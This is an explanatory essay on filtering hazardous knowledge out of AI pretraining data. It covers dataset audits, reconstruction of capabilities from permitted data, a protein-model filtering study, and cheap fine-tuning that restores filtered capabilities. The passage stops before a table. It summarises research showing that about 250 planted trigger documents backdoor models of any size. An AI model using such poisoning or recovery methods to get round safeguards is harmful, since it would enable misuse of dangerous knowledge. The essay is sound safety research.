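According to 404 Media, Google's developers trained their first Imagen model partly on LAION-400M, found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the dataset, and never released the model. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels the whole dataset instead of a sample, and covers the images as well as the text. Later auditors can use the labels to look up rare categories directly, though any systematic mistake by the labelling software affects all of their results.

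### Filters with the same purpose remove different text

Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran three classifiers that developers have used to remove toxic language. Google's Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a fastText classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90 per cent of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 35.8 per cent of those that fastText flagged. Profanity-check and fastText agreed on about a quarter of the roughly 3,900 sentences that at least one of them flagged.

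The word lists also differed in what they matched. The C4 list mostly matched words about sex, while HateBase, a list drawn from hate speech, matched words about race and insults against women. Two developers could both say they "removed toxic content" and have removed almost entirely different text.

Low overlap between the two classifiers has two possible causes. If both are precise, each misses most of what the other catches, so both have low recall. If they are imprecise, much of the disagreement is false alarms. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't have people label the flagged sentences, so their results can't show which cause applies.

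The study also shows that quality filters can raise the share of harmful text. A filter trained to select text resembling Wikipedia removed 15 per cent of all sentences but only about 10 per cent of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful (9.5 per cent in the paper's table, 6.5 in its text). A filter trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to removed 45 per cent of all sentences and 31 per cent of the harmful ones. The harmful share of the text therefore rose by about 6 per cent with the first filter and 26 per cent with the second.

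Quality filters probably favour hazardous science even more strongly, because it tends to be well edited, with long sentences and technical vocabulary. Running a quality filter after a hazard filter might therefore raise the leak rate, since it would remove a larger share of harmless pages than of leaked ones.

### Hazardous text has no list of known documents

An auditor looking for abuse images can start with millions of hashes that specialist organisations have collected and checked over many years. Nobody appears to maintain a comparable list of dangerous documents in biology or chemistry. The closest is the WMDP collection, but it consists of papers on relevant subjects, whether or not the papers themselves are dangerous.

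Building a list of hazardous texts would also be harder. Analysts who classify abuse images apply a legal definition, whereas experts would often disagree about whether a paper on a virus is dangerous. Hashes work for abuse images because the people who share them copy the same files again and again. The same procedure, however, can appear in a thesis, a translation and a forum post that share hardly a sentence. Hashes could find exact or near-exact copies of a known document, but not a reworded version.

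The most efficient part of Thiel's method becomes slow without a list to check against. PhotoDNA checked each candidate automatically, so his team could check 2,773 candidates found from 27 starting images while expecting most to be harmless. An auditor could find the nearest neighbours of 27 known hazardous papers in a text corpus just as easily, but an expert would have to read the results. At two minutes each, 2,773 documents would take more than 90 hours.

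O'Brien and colleagues published the text of their corpus rather than links, so an auditor today can read exactly what the models were trained on, without losing 30 per cent of it to dead links. Publishing the text also makes a withdrawal less effective. Copies of the corpus keep their hazardous documents indefinitely, whereas LAION's old list points to fewer abuse images each year as hosts remove them.

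Abuse images and hazardous text also call for different standards. An abuse image harms the child in it whenever somebody copies it, so any number above zero is a failure. A pathogen paper that gets through a filter matters mainly for what a model learns from it, and a model may learn nothing useful from just one. Even for images, Thiel cautions that the number found doesn't show how much they influenced the models, which might produce abuse images by combining adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children.

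### What an auditor of hazardous text can copy

LAION-5B and C4 were both open to inspection. Thiel told Hendrix that he could do the analysis only because LAION had been transparent about its data, and he suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees. The findings don't show that open datasets are worse, because outsiders can't tell how well developers of closed models filtered their data.

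Auditors can use a filter's own scores to decide where to search. LAION published an "unsafe" score for every picture, and Thiel used it to pick a few hundred thousand candidates from billions. The developer of a hazard filter could publish its classifier's score for every retained document, or give the scores to an auditor in confidence, so the auditor could sample more heavily near the threshold. Thiel also used exact hashes, which didn't depend on the score. An auditor of text would also need a method that doesn't depend on the classifier's score.

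Text filtering shares LAION's clean-up problem, which gets worse as the filter becomes more precise. Anyone with a corpus from before and after filtering can compare the two to find the documents the developer thought dangerous. LAION hid each illegal link among about 29,000 others. If 5 per cent of the documents that the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist removed were hazardous, each would be hidden among only about 20, and with a filter of 98 per cent precision, nearly all the removed documents would be hazardous. A public release like the one Dodge and colleagues made of C4 lets outsiders measure recall, but it would also help the people the filter is meant to stop. A developer could give the removed documents to vetted auditors and publish only the retained corpus, but someone with a public crawl and the published filter could still recreate the set of removed documents.

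Lists and filters also go out of date. Thiel found abuse images on large social media platforms that scan uploads for known images, and he suspected that many had been uploaded before the scanning began or before their hashes were added to the lists. A hazard filter can likewise miss text about a technique that experts recognize as dangerous only after the developer has filtered the corpus. A developer who has stored the corpus can run a new filter over it and count what the first one missed, but a model already trained on the corpus will have seen that text.

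## Learning a hazardous capability from harmless documents

The gaps described so far all come from hazardous documents that the filter missed. Even if it caught them all, a model might still learn a dangerous capability by combining information from documents that the filter correctly kept.

### How a model could get there

A model could combine facts that people have published separately. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson gave the classic example of what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". Some medical papers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually thick blood, and others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Swanson connected the two and proposed fish oil as a treatment. Before then, a filter meant to keep that idea from a model would have had no document to remove, because none stated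 it.

Filters evaluate documents one at a time, so they can't detect that two documents are informative together. Checking combinations is impractical. The roughly 375 million pretraining documents that the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist retained form about 70 quadrillion pairs, and software that checked a billion pairs a second would need more than two years. A developer could block a chain of inference by removing the documents needed for one step, such as every paper on blood thickness, but those papers have many other uses.

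Models can also learn facts that no document states. Suppose several web pages each give the distance from an unnamed town to a different well-known city. One distance places the town somewhere on a circle, two usually leave two possible locations, and a third determines which is correct.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the early experiments on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses clues from its training data rather than from the prompt. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues found that models could work out a hidden concept from training examples that each gave only part of the information needed to identify it, and could then use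 the concept in new tasks.

This ability may depend on how capable the model is. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers trained two models on facts about fictitious chatbots. GPT-4o could then infer which chatbot had produced the sample replies in its training data, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. The paper warns that such inferences are harder to monitor than reasoning from a prompt, where a classifier can scan the input. Both models date from 2024, so current models may do better. But the researchers built the training data for this experiment, and its clues were presumably far more concentrated than they would be among hundreds of millions of web pages.

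Finally, a model could derive an answer from general science. Suppose a filter removed every document that gives the length of a pendulum that takes one second to swing each way. A model that had learned the formula for a pendulum's period, *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*), could rearrange it:

*L* = *gT*² / 4π² = 9.81 × 2² / 39.5 ≈ 0.99 metres

Removing the answer achieves nothing here unless the filter also removes the formula, which is in most introductory physics textbooks.

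The pendulum is an easy case because the answer follows from theory. Practical skills often depend on details that people found by trial and error. A model that had never read a bread recipe might work out from general biology that yeast makes dough rise, but probably not how much salt to add or how long to let the dough rise. Filtering is likely to work better against knowledge of such details.

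### Protein models trained without viruses

A text model's test scores don't easily show whether it pieced together a hazardous capability from permitted science or learned it from hazardous documents that the classifier missed. After Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered their corpus, two-thirds of the model's above-chance score on the WMDP questions remained. The model could have learned those answers from either source or both.

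Proteins are easier to study because public databases record which organism each one comes from. A filter that uses those records removes nearly every protein that they assign to the targeted group, so what a model still learns about that group comes mostly from data that the filter was right to keep. The UK government's AI Security Institute published such an experiment in October 2026.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each kind of amino acid. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein language models. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, each on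 about 315 billion tokens from nearly 50 million proteins.

One filter removed all 434,907 viral proteins, or 0.9 per cent of the data. A broader filter also removed their close relatives, which are non-viral proteins that share at least 30 per cent of their letters with a viral protein over most of their length. There were about 1.9 million of these, because viruses and their hosts exchange genes, and the broader filter removed 4.8 per cent of the data in total. The researchers also trained models with narrower filters, which removed only proteins from virus families that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, or only those from families that infect humans.

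They then tested how well each model predicted hidden letters in 5,161 viral proteins that none of the models had trained on. They measured loss in nats, a logarithmic unit. If a filter adds *d* nats to the loss, the filtered model gives the correct letter a probability that is lower, on average, by a factor of *e*⁻ᵈ. The last column concerns a separate test, described below, of how well the models predict the effects of mutations:

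| Model size (weights) | Added loss without viral proteins | Added loss without viral proteins or relatives | Change in mutation score without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.007 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.020 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.086 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.161 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.259 | −0.124 |

For the largest model, which has 3 billion weights, removing the viral proteins lowered the average probability of the correct letter by 16 per cent, and removing their non-viral relatives as well lowered it by 23 per cent in total. The relatives therefore account for about a third of the broader filter's effect on this model, compared with 14 per cent at 150 million weights. Larger models evidently learned more about viral proteins from non-viral ones.

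Removing the relatives mattered even more for predicting which distant parts of a protein's chain touch once it has folded. For the model with 650 million weights, removing viral proteins lowered precision on viral proteins by 1.7 percentage points, and removing their relatives too lowered it by 3.6. The smaller corpus can't explain these drops, because loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every model size.

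### How much of the gain from scale survived

To predict the effect of a mutation, the software hides one position in a protein and compares the probability that the model gives to the new letter, *b*, with the probability of the original letter, *a*:

score = log *p*(*b*) − log *p*(*a*)

A low score suggests that the mutation damages the protein. The researchers ranked mutations by score and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

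On 31 sets of measurements from viral proteins, scaling the unfiltered model from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the correlation by 0.196. The models trained without viral proteins gained 0.071, or 36 per cent as much (95 per cent confidence interval, 13 to 60 per cent). On 186 non-viral sets, the gains were almost equal.

The filtered models thus got better at predicting mutations in a group of proteins they had never seen. But the 36 per cent is an average over the whole range of sizes. The two sets of models performed almost equally well up to 150 million weights, and 0.105 of the 0.125 shortfall arose above that size. The largest filtered models therefore probably kept less than 36 per cent of the gains from the most recent increases in size.

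How much carried over also depended on the property being predicted. At the two largest sizes, filtering hurt predictions of a viral protein's fitness (how well it does its job) more than predictions of its stability. Maiwald and colleagues think that general knowledge transfers more for some types of prediction than for others. This would make sense, since much the same physics keeps a protein folded in any organism, while fitness depends on what a particular virus needs.

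### Losses concentrated in one virus family

The viral filter mainly reduced performance on one family, Retroviridae, which includes HIV. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, Retroviridae accounted for about 77.5 per cent of the loss that the filter added to the largest model. It also accounted for more than half of the total drop in correlation, although it supplied only six of the 31 sets of mutation measurements. The next largest drop, in Flaviviridae, was based on three sets, and its confidence interval included zero. In two other families, correlation fell by only 0.018 and 0.010.

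The results for the other families don't show that the models worked them out from non-viral proteins, because a filter can only take away what the unfiltered model would have learned. Retroviridae was also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. At 3 billion weights, their loss on it was 1.05 nats, against 1.64 for the next best family, which means they gave the correct letter an average probability of about 35 and 19 per cent respectively. Across virus families, filtering tended to worsen predictions more where the unfiltered model had done better.

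If filtering lowers a correlation only from 0.05 to 0.04, the drop is small because the unfiltered model had almost no ability to begin with. ESM-2 models do worse on viral proteins than other protein models do, so filtering might lower a stronger design's scores more in the families that barely changed here. A developer who reports how much a filter lowered a score should therefore also report the unfiltered model's score and the score expected from guessing.

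The narrower filters provide some evidence against reconstruction. When the researchers removed only some virus families from the training data, models with 650 million weights got worse on those families and hardly changed on the rest. The models therefore depended on data from a family or its close relatives, and didn't readily generalise from other viruses.

### Getting the capability back

The filtered models recovered quickly once the researchers fine-tuned them on the removed proteins. The largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to match the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins, which would cost 47 to 79 US dollars at 4 dollars an hour. Matching the unfiltered model's average score on mutations would cost about 16 to 23 dollars on the same assumptions. The recovered models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats for models with 650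 million weights, and still scored below the unfiltered model on a few sets of mutation measurements.

The cost grew with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. The figures also exclude the work of finding the removed data. That exclusion is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public, but text on a rarer subject could be much harder to collect.

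A second fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to harmless documents because it tested fine-tuning without viral data. The researchers fine-tuned the largest model trained without viral proteins or their relatives on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its average correlation on 18 sets of viral measurements rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any fine-tuning. Adding some viral measurements to the fine-tuning data closed 82 per cent of the gap.

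The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead of the filtered one. On 16 further viral sets, chosen because they didn't resemble the fine-tuning data, training on non-viral measurements closed only 33 per cent of the original gap. Even so, a developer who tests a filtered model only right after pretraining may underestimate how much capability it can later gain from permitted data.

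The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the differences between sizes are less certain. They stopped after 150,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, while the effect of filtering was still growing. They also measured prediction, and nobody has established how a change in these scores would affect biological risk.

### Other biological models trained without viral data

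Developers of widely used biological models have applied similar filters. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Those of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

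Outside researchers have questioned how much the Evo 2 filter achieved. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson present a study of open-weight models like Evo 2. Scale AI, which took part, also describes the study. The researchers built a test framework called BioRiskEval and found that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers, which lie between its input and output, and that common techniques can recover it. A model's answers alone could therefore understate what it had learned from permitted sequences.

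Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes excluded from its pretraining data and improved some of its dual-use abilities. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. Without that comparison, an outsider can't tell how much of the ability the filter removed. The same problem arises for any text model whose developer trains only the filtered version.

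### Whether better reasoning closes the gap

The best evidence that text filters prevent reconstruction comes from the filtered 6.9-billion-weight models of O'Brien and colleagues. They scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio, while their general abilities, including college-level biology, hardly changed. If ordinary biology were enough for these models to work out the answers, their scores should have stayed well above chance. But many of the questions ask for specific facts, which are hard to derive, and a model of that size is a weak reasoner. The result is much weaker evidence about a model that can work on a problem through thousands of intermediate steps.

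A reader of the paper's announcement, in O'Brien's *Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argued that general text may contain "shadows" of the removed knowledge, which a model might piece together from basic science, engineering principles, news and fiction. The reader added that a model would do this with the same abilities that make it useful, so a developer couldn't remove them without crippling it. People first invented every dangerous technique without a document that described it, but they had laboratories and could learn from failed experiments, unlike a model working only from its training text. The reader conceded that language models had so far been poor at this kind of innovation.

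Rathi and Radford trained models spanning two orders of magnitude in size and found that filtering medical text became more effective as models grew. The same pattern appeared in the protein study and in an experiment with GRAM, a related method described in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

GRAM, which AE Studio developed with Anthropic, adds groups of extra neurons to every layer of a model, one group for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but the software updates only the virology group. Deleting that group after training removes the model's knowledge of virology. GRAM worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the difference between keeping the group and deleting it grew with model size.

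All of these experiments compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. The filtered model can keep improving even as the gap between them widens. In the protein study, the filtered models got better on viral proteins as they grew, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones. The risk of misuse depends on what the filtered model can do, and that model could eventually become dangerous even while falling further behind the unfiltered one.

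These models were also far smaller than the strongest current systems, and the protein and GRAM experiments mainly measured how well models predict sequences or text. They are good evidence about whether knowledge spreads from permitted data as models grow, but not much evidence about whether a strong reasoner could fill the remaining gaps by working through a problem step by step.

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has since become more pessimistic about filtering. He writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026) that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve", and he worries that his paper was too positive about the method. In 2025 he thought that giving a model dangerous documents helped an attacker little, since the attacker could read them directly. He changed his mind partly because models now greatly speed up his own research,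 even though he can write the code himself.

This is an opinion based on experience, not a measurement. It also mostly concerns attackers who supply the missing knowledge through fine-tuning or the prompt, whereas in reconstruction the model isn't given that knowledge. Still, a model that reasons better about a document in its prompt can probably also make better use of the general science it learned in training.

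A developer could widen the filter until too little of the harmless material remains for a model to learn the hazardous capability from it. In the protein study, this barely reduced performance on non-viral proteins, even when the filter removed 4.8 per cent of the data. But that measure doesn't capture the effect on people who need a model that understands viruses, such as vaccine researchers. Widening the filter could do more damage to models trained on text. Certain dangerous abilities may overlap so much with ordinary knowledge that developers can't remove one without damaging the other, which Anthropic describes as an open problem for both filtering and GRAM.

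A developer could at least test for reconstruction by asking indirect questions. To check whether a model can work out the pendulum's length, the developer could ask how long a string must be for a weight hanging from it to take one second to swing each way, without using the word "pendulum". A model that answers this question but fails the direct one has the ability and just doesn't know the name.

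The comparison between the two protein filters could also work for text. A developer would train one small model without the hazardous documents, and a second without either the hazardous documents or the permitted documents closest to them in meaning. If the second model did worse on hazardous subjects but equally well elsewhere, the first had learned part of the capability from those permitted documents. A multiple-choice test couldn't show this if the first model already scored at chance, so the developer would need a measure that could still get worse, such as the model's loss on hazardous text.

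## How much leaked data is enough to teach a capability

A model trained on a filtered corpus still learns from the hazardous documents the filter missed. A developer can estimate their number by random sampling, but the estimate is of little use without some idea of how many it takes to teach a model something dangerous.

### Share of the corpus or number of documents

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, a million of them hazardous, and the filter has 98 per cent recall. About 20,000 hazardous documents leak, or 0.002 per cent of the retained corpus. The developer then trains a larger model on a corpus ten times the size, with the same mix of text and the same filter. Now 200,000 hazardous documents leak, which is still 0.002 per cent.

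If learning depends on the share of hazardous text, the larger leak is no worse than the smaller one, because ten times as much harmless text surrounds it. If it depends on the number of documents, the second model has ten times as much to learn from, although the filter's recall is the same. A developer who wants to accept at most *k* leaked documents from a corpus with *h* hazardous ones needs

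recall = 1 − *k* / *h*

To keep the leak at 20,000 documents, the filter would need 99.8 per cent recall on the larger corpus and 99.98 per cent on a corpus ten times larger than that.

How many leaked documents are enough also depends on what they are about. Suppose the million hazardous documents cover 1,000 techniques, with 1,000 documents on each. A filter with 98 per cent recall might let through 20 documents on every technique, or it might catch everything on 980 techniques and miss every document on the other 20, perhaps because the blocklist lacks their names. The second leak is probably much more dangerous, although recall is the same in both cases.

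Researchers who followed the open model OLMo-7B through pretraining found that its recall of a fact depended mainly on how often the fact appeared. This result doesn't show whether the number of appearances or the share of the corpus matters, because within a single corpus a fact that appears twice as often also makes up twice the share of it. Separating the two requires planting the same number of documents in corpora of different sizes.

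### A fixed number of planted documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns the backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

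The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

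The researchers measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger means the model's writing has noticeably broken down. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents weren't enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-weight one. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model.

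Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and planted documents that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Models trained on the same number of planted documents switched language about equally often, although the planted share varied between 0.1 and 5 per cent. The number of documents also mattered more than the share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

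Earlier findings on the effect of model size conflict. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned three sizes of LLaMA on the same dataset. The attack worked on the 7-billion-weight model when 3 per cent of the examples were poisoned, but needed at least 5 per cent at 13 billion weights and 10 per cent at 30 billion. The largest model therefore needed more than three times as many poisoned examples as the smallest. The paper's explanation is that larger models need more data to memorise the backdoor. These attacks used fine-tuning on a small task, so they may reveal little about pretraining, but they are a reason not to assume that larger models always learn from fewer examples.

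### Whether a trigger can stand in for knowledge

A backdoor is easier for a model to learn than a laboratory technique. All 250 documents teach the same association, and the model needs no knowledge to write random tokens. The trigger presumably appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text teaches the model to respond differently. Each document about a technique covers part of it, may contradict the others, and can leave out steps the model would need.

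In other ways, knowledge may be easier to learn. Nothing else in the corpus helps a model connect a meaningless phrase with gibberish, but a paper about a virus builds on biology that the model has learned from thousands of permitted documents. With that background, the model might need only a few documents to learn a new fact.

250 documents therefore shouldn't be used as a safe limit for hazardous text. In the example with 1,000 techniques, an evenly spread leak contains 20 documents per technique in the smaller corpus and 200 in the larger one. If models learned knowledge exactly as they learn triggers, 200 documents would fall between the 100 that failed and the 250 that worked, but there is no particular reason to think they do.

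Even the finding that dilution barely affects the learning of triggers may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. The Hubble models, built to study memorisation, were trained on corpora of two sizes with the same texts inserted, and those trained on the smaller corpus memorised the texts better. Dilution may therefore weaken the learning of specific texts. Its effect on hazardous knowledge could lie between these two cases, so that a corpus ten times larger with ten times the leaked text would teach at least as much as the original, but less than ten times as much.

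The timing of a leak may also matter. After the language-switching backdoor had become almost perfectly reliable, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed the planted documents into the training batches, but they didn't draw a general rule because they had only three runs. If knowledge fades in the same way, hazardous text in the annealing stage is a greater concern than the same amount early in pretraining, because little training follows that stage.

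Models forget leaked text too slowly for developers to rely on forgetting. Rathi and Radford trained models on unfiltered text and switched the filter on partway through. The later they switched it on, the less effective it was, and filtering only near the end was exponentially worse than filtering throughout. A developer therefore can't make up for an unfiltered main corpus by carefully filtering the annealing data used at the end of training.

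### Filters made worse on purpose

Researchers can also study leaks by making a filter worse and measuring what the model learns. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their token classifier's decisions, the filter's effect fell along a power law. A small increase in errors weakened the filter a lot when the classifier was fairly accurate and much less when it was already poor.

This is roughly what one would expect if the amount of leaked text matters. A filter that misses 2 per cent of medical tokens lets through twice as many as one that misses 1 per cent, whereas going from 40 to 41 per cent increases the leak by only a fortieth. If so, improving a good filter by one percentage point helps more than improving a bad one by the same amount. But the random flips also discarded harmless tokens, and the classifier made errors of its own, so the experiment didn't cover the very low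 miss rates that developers of hazard filters would want.

Rathi and Radford measure the effect of a filter in terms of compute. They trained a series of unfiltered models and plotted their loss on medical text against the compute used to train them. For each filtered model, they then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. If *C* is the compute used for the filtered model and *C*ᵦ is the compute for the equivalent unfiltered one, then

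slowdown = *C* / *C*ᵦ

For models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token filtering that replaces medical tokens with a marker. The second figure means that the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute.

A slowdown is easier to picture as a reduction in model size. Training text in these experiments grows in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore makes the 1.8-billion-weight model about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights, and a 7,000-fold slowdown makes it about as good as one with 22 million. The paper describes a series that starts at 61 million weights, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to rely on extending the trend below the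 smallest model.

Slowdowns also look larger than the differences in loss behind them. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.1, for example, a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss 1.4 times as high, and a slowdown of 7,000 a loss 2.4 times as high. Doubling the compute would lower the loss by only about 7 per cent, so closing even a modest gap in loss would take a lot of compute.

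The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. This is some evidence that a growing leak does not soon cancel a filter's benefit. The 1.8-billion-weight model trained on about 30 times as much text as the smallest one, and so on about 30 times as much leaked medical text, but it still fell further behind an unfiltered model of its own size. Some of the filtered models' improvement with size may still have come from the larger leak.

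Rathi and Radford compensate for a poor classifier by setting a very low threshold and training a larger model. This works because the filter removes nearly all of the hazardous text but only most of the harmless text that resembles it, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subject from what remains. In their tests on models of up to 521 million weights, stricter filters gave a better trade-off between medicine and other subjects as models grew, although they also made the models worse at everything.

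This argument depends on large models learning a lot from little text, and they would presumably learn from leaked hazardous text just as efficiently. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the benefit of filtering might stop growing and reverse at some model size, once models can pick up a dangerous capability from the few samples that slip through. They call for experiments beyond 7 billion weights. Their own experiments stopped at 1.8 billion, so the upward trend doesn't rule out a reversal in models hundreds of times larger.

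### Confining missed documents to a removable part of the model

Developers can also accept that some hazardous documents will go unlabelled and control which weights those documents change. Like GRAM, the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) confines what the model learns from labelled target text to a region that the developer later deletes. The researchers tested it on a model with 28 million weights and labelled only part of the target data. It worked especially well under these conditions, but the model performed worse on other text.

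The same experiment included a rival method that used separate modules for the target text and for everything else. Deleting the target module worked only when every target story was labelled, because any unlabelled stories trained the module that the researchers kept.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version. In one test they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to each other) and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in every layer. Training then treated three kinds of text differently:

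1. Text confidently labelled as hazardous updates only the reserved weights.
2. Text confidently labelled as harmless trains the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learns to work without them.
3. Text with no confident label updates all the weights in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Hazardous documents that the classifier missed are in the third group, so they could teach the whole model, but Shilov and colleagues found that they mostly updated the reserved weights. A likely reason is that the reserved weights have already learned the subject from the labelled documents, so they contribute most to predicting the unlabelled ones, and training mostly adjusts the weights that contribute most to a prediction.

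Researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left a varying share of the Spanish stories unlabelled to simulate a filter with a known miss rate. With ordinary filtering, the model's loss on Spanish fell quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through. With reserved weights, it fell more slowly, and at every miss rate above zero the model knew less Spanish than after filtering. If half of the tokens were Spanish, a miss rate of 1 per cent would leave about 6 million Spanish tokens, which is a lot of simple text for such a small model.

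The model trained with this method was somewhat worse at English than the filtered one. A second test trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The model needed about 6 per cent more compute to reach the same loss on other subjects, but it knew less biology than a filtered model with the same general ability, even though the biology labels came from a real, imperfect classifier.

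These results may overstate how well the method would work for weapons knowledge. Spanish differs from English in almost every word, whereas a hazardous paper shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology. The unlabelled Spanish stories were also presumably similar to the labelled ones. A real filter misses documents because they are unusual, and if the missed documents don't resemble the labelled ones, the reserved weights may have no advantage in predicting them. Leakage into the other weights fell as Shilov and colleagues scaled their models from 8 million to 64 million weights, but those models are far too small to show what would happen in a commercial one.

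Maiwald and colleagues, who also cite Roland and colleagues (2026) for this technique, point out that it lets one training run produce both a complete model for trusted users and one without the hazardous knowledge for everyone else.

Lee and colleagues (2025) apply unlearning to a model that has already learned the hazardous material, then train a fresh model to imitate the result (distillation). According to Rathi and Radford, the new model can match one trained only on harmless data. This might help a developer who discovers a large leak after training, though it requires training a second model. O'Brien and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues tested only models of up to 500 million weights and up to 500 steps of fine-tuning.

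### Fine-tuning as a measured dose

Deliberately leaving hazardous text in a large pretraining run is expensive, because testing each amount requires training a new model. Adding the text afterwards by fine-tuning is much cheaper, and the researcher knows exactly how many tokens of it the model received.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on WMDP's forget set for about 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens in all. Two of the four runs changed all of the model's weights, and two used LoRA, which trains small added components instead. The filtered models still resisted the attack at the end, after more than ten times the fine-tuning needed to undo earlier protections applied after pretraining.

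Mixing ordinary encyclopedia text into the papers didn't make the attack any stronger. Fine-tuning on the encyclopedia text alone didn't raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a finished model processes hazardous text. This suggests that circuit breaking only hid knowledge the model still had, whereas filtering kept the model from learning it. None of the researchers' protections held when they fine-tuned a model and also gave it a passage containing the answer.

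The 305 million tokens include each paper twice, so the attack used about 150 million tokens of distinct text. At an average of 1,200 tokens per document, the 20,000-document leak in the opening example contains about 24 million tokens, a sixth as much. The 200,000-document leak contains about 240 million, more than the distinct text used in the attack. If leaked text taught a model no better than fine-tuning text, the smaller leak would be well within what the filtered models withstood, while the larger one would be outside the tested range.

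An attacker can afford the same amount of fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 US dollars. They take the reported 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips as the total for all four runs, which gives about 10 chip-hours for one run that changes every weight, or 50 dollars at 5 dollars an hour. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be 170 dollars. They also assume that 305 million tokens are enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted that amount, so a full recovery might take longer. Even a run ten times as long would cost only 500 to 1,700 dollars.

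O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps isn't much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They argue that the main obstacle is getting good data. WMDP was expensive to produce even though it covers only harmless stand-in knowledge, and a genuinely hazardous dataset could be much harder to put together. Maiwald and colleagues make the same qualification, and their protein models recovered for under 80 dollars partly because the missing sequences were public. O'Brien and colleagues also say that little is known about how the effort put into collecting a hazardous dataset relates to its effectiveness for fine-tuning.

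Glarou and Jaggi measured the dose for four protections at four model sizes. For each model, they counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring its loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model. DETER, their own method, adds suppression steps, which train the model against medical text, to document filtering. RMU is a widely used unlearning method, applied here after document filtering. The table gives the number of fine-tuning tokens in millions:

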